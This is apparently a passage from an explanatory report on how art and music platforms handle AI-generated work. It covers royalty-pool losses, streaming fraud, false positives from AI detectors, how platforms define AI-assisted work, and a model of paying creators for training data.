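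However, the rise on Graffiti Kingdom may be partly due to the Lofter controversy, which fell entirely within the first month after the ban. Artists with accounts on both sites could have moved their new work to the one that had just banned AI. If so, part of the ban's apparent benefit came from Lofter's mistake, and a ban introduced at a quieter time would achieve less.

Popular artists, artists who used several platforms and artists who already disliked AI cut their posting on Lofter the most. Losing popular artists is especially harmful to a platform because they attract much of the audience. Artists with accounts elsewhere may have posted there instead, so they didn't necessarily share less art overall.

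Artists said they opposed AI mainly because it might replace them, its work was poor and it infringed copyright. Lofter's apologies mostly addressed copyright and the passing off of AI pictures as original work. Lofter also promised a separate section for AI pictures, but a year later the researchers found no sign of one. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* advises that what a platform tells creators about authorship, training data and pay can influence whether they stay.

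### What do AI plays cost musicians?

When a service pays from a fixed royalty pool, every AI play it counts lowers the rate for human music. If AI tracks add 5 million plays to 100 million human ones in a €1 million pool, the rate falls from 1 cent per play to about 0.95 cents, and human musicians together lose about €48,000. The pool would have to grow by 5% to make up for this. New subscribers attracted by AI music could increase it, but existing subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they play.

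If the service stops paying for AI tracks, human musicians return to 1 cent per play only if it also excludes AI plays when dividing the money. If it counts those plays and keeps their share, human musicians still get 0.95 cents per play.

How much musicians lose depends on how often AI tracks are played, because a track that nobody plays earns nothing. The table applies Deezer's figures, including its estimate that up to 85% of AI plays in 2025 were fraudulent, to a pool of €1 million.

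| AI's assumed share of the pool | Human musicians' loss |
|---|---|
| Its share of uploads on peak days (about 50%) | €500,000 |
| Its share of plays (1–3%) | €10,000–30,000 |
| Its share after Deezer excludes the fraudulent AI plays (about 0.15–0.46%) | €1,500–4,600 |

The lowest row is optimistic because it uses the highest fraud rate and assumes Deezer catches all the fraud. Even so, a headline about uploads could make the present loss look a hundred times larger than it is.

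Wendel also cites a much gloomier forecast by PMP Strategy and CISAC, an association of authors' rights societies, that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. AI music's current share of listening on Deezer is far below 25%, so the forecast could come true on a service like Deezer only if AI music became much more popular.

### Would a ban stop streaming fraud?

WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, explains that when fraudsters use bots to play their own tracks, the royalties they collect come out of everyone else's share. AI makes this fraud easier to hide. Ten million plays of one song by an unknown musician look suspicious, but a thousand plays of each of 10,000 AI songs may not.

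Most fraud on Deezer doesn't seem to involve AI tracks, though. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8% of all plays were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks had 3% of plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for 2.55% of all plays, or about a third of the fraud. If they had 1% of plays, they accounted for about a tenth of the fraud. A ban on AI music would therefore leave at least two thirds of the fraudulent plays, and some of the people who fake plays of AI tracks would switch to other tracks.

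Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations does even less against fraud because bots don't need recommendations. It mainly affects AI musicians who hope for real listeners. It also makes AI music look more fraudulent by reducing genuine plays. If AI tracks get 85 fake plays and 15 genuine ones, 85% of their plays are fraudulent. Another 85 genuine plays from recommendations would lower that share to 46% without changing the number of fake plays.

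Refusing to pay for fake plays targets the problem more directly, and Deezer does this whether a person or AI made the track. In July 2026 it also announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Deleting unplayed tracks easily removes many AI uploads, but unless the rule covers only AI tracks, it could also remove an obscure album that took a musician years to make.

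### Human musicians caught by the rules

In autumn 2026, the distributor TuneCore flagged a song by the dancehall veteran Papa Michigan as AI. He responded with a post showing the studio and the musicians who played on the track, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026). A distributor delivers songs to many streaming services, so a wrong flag can keep a song off all of them, including those that allow AI music.

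Other musicians have had similar trouble. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, complains that a crackdown on AI songs has also deleted real artists' work, and singles out the distributor DistroKid. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, argues that the detectors now do more harm than good. Neither shows how often such mistakes happen, so Boisvert's conclusion is premature. But independent musicians do have fewer ways to get a mistake corrected than artists with a record company.

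Part of the problem is that companies can treat a detector's estimate as a verdict. King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, gives the example of a song that scores "93% human". That is a strong result, but a distributor that required 95% would still reject the song.

A platform that bans AI work needs stronger evidence before it acts than one that only labels or demotes it, because the same mistake does more harm. If one in a thousand of the tracks that Tidal plans to remove is human-made, Tidal will delete about 27,000 human-made tracks. On Deezer, a musician whose song was mistaken for AI work would lose recommendations and have the song falsely labeled, but her fans could still find it and she would still earn from their plays.

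Bandcamp asks users to report music that sounds AI-generated and reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion", according to Blunt Magazine. This lets Bandcamp act quickly without proof, but it also exposes musicians to mistaken or malicious reports. When Graffiti Kingdom punished someone for uploading AI pictures, it limited the damage by leaving the person's account and other work in place.

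### How much AI is too much?

Bans vary widely in how they treat AI-assisted work. The print shop INPRNT forbids only fully AI-generated art. Newgrounds, a site for games, animation and art, allows limited uses, such as an AI background behind a hand-drawn character, if the artist discloses them. Fur Affinity, an art site for fans of animal characters, forbids AI work and anything derived from it, so a painting made over an AI sketch would break the rule. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, bans AI pictures from portfolios but lets members post labelled ones for news and discussion.

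Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) points out that Bandcamp's phrase "in substantial part" leaves room for musicians who use AI for small jobs, such as cleaning up a recording. Many listeners hold a similar view. Wendel reports that in an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with little human involvement.

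The rules are harder to apply to a songwriter who writes the words and melody herself and has AI perform them. Bandcamp would probably count the song as substantially AI-generated because AI produced all the audio. Deezer's rule covers only "fully AI-generated" tracks, so it seems to exclude her song. But a detector analyses only the sound, which doesn't show who wrote the melody, so Deezer may well treat her song the same way as one made from a one-line prompt.

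### Evasion and demand for AI work

A ban discourages creators from disclosing that they used AI. Bandcamp removes a song if the musician declares it as AI, whereas an artist who declares an AI picture on Pixiv can keep it on the site. A platform with a ban therefore gives up most of the information creators could provide and has to rely on detectors and reports. Separation gives creators a weaker reason to hide AI use. An undeclared AI picture on Pixiv can compete in the main rankings and reach people who filter out AI work.

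Filters and demotion also depend on detection when creators don't declare their AI use. Deezer's detector can recognise music from popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer says the detector is getting better at recognising music from tools it has no examples of. Someone who wants to evade it has a reason to keep changing tools. A service that licenses the same detector will miss the same songs as Deezer.

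A ban also keeps AI work from people who want it. In Deezer's survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated track at least once out of curiosity, and 41% wanted to filter such music out. Someone can try one song and then avoid the rest, so the 61% figure isn't evidence of lasting demand. The stock-image site described earlier is better evidence that some customers want AI work, because its total sales rose by an estimated 82% after it began accepting AI images.

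A filter can satisfy both groups, but only if people use it. About 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, so many may see no need for a filter. If a quarter of the 41% who want one turn it on, only about 10% of users will be using it. Hiding AI music by default would protect human musicians' income much more, and listeners who wanted AI music could still turn it back on.

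Filters don't help a creator whose customers don't care who made the work, such as a composer of background music for advertisements.

### Could paying creators for training data backfire?

Some policymakers want platforms to pay creators whose work trains AI and to let them opt out. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could raise creators' income while taking away their customers.

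The model has one platform and two creators, one of whom makes better work. Buyers' tastes differ and neither creator suits everyone, but an AI trained on both creators' work can match any buyer's taste exactly. Buyers can buy from either creator, generate something with the platform's AI or buy nothing. The platform sets one price for human work and another for AI work. Staying on the platform costs the creators money, and if one leaves, she takes her training data with her.

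If the weaker creator isn't paid for training data, she stays only if she sells enough. The platform wants her data, so it keeps the price of human work low enough to leave her some customers. If she is paid a share of the AI revenue for her data, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human work and push buyers towards the AI, whose price and quality don't change.

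The table applies the model's formulas to the paper's example, with a creator's share of 30% and an AI that would have no value without the creators' data. It assumes 1,000 potential buyers and sets one unit of the model's money at €10.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | €2.75 | €3.51 | €6.25 |
| Price of AI work | – | €5.50 | €5.50 |
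| Better creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Better creator's income | €351 | €367 | €904 |
| Weaker creator's income | €103 | €52 | €763 |
| Platform's income | €1,059 | €4,289 | €3,889 |

In this example, when the platform pays creators for training data, human sales fall from about 40% of buyers to 7.5%, yet both creators earn far more. Without payment, the weaker creator earns only just enough to cover the cost of staying on the platform. Buyers are worse off with payment, because those who prefer human work have to pay much more for it or switch to AI. The platform also earns less, so it would pay for the data only if the law required it. When creators have higher costs, the platform may choose to pay because keeping them through sales becomes too expensive.

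The difference between paying creators for their data and not paying them grows as the AI improves. Without payment, the platform charges more for AI work, but human sales don't change. With payment, human sales shrink until the AI serves every buyer and both creators earn money only from their data. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the payment was meant to achieve. It may satisfy a photographer who wants to pay her rent, but not one who wants people to see her pictures.

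These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If AI takes a lot of effort to use, the weaker creator keeps some customers even when creators are paid a share of the AI revenue. The model assumes that creators split this share equally, which favors the weaker one. If they were paid by how much their data improved the AI, a creator whose data added little might not earn enough to stay. The model also takes the quality of human work as given, so it can't show whether creators would keep making good new work for the AI when nobody buys it from them.

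The most doubtful assumption is that the platform needs each creator's data. With only two creators, losing one seriously damages the AI, so a creator's threat to leave protects her sales. A real stock-image site has many contributors and would lose little if one photographer left. It may also have a permanent licence to the pictures she has already uploaded, in which case it would keep her data after she left. Such a platform has little reason to protect her sales even if it pays her nothing for training, so a payment could raise her income without her losing many more customers.
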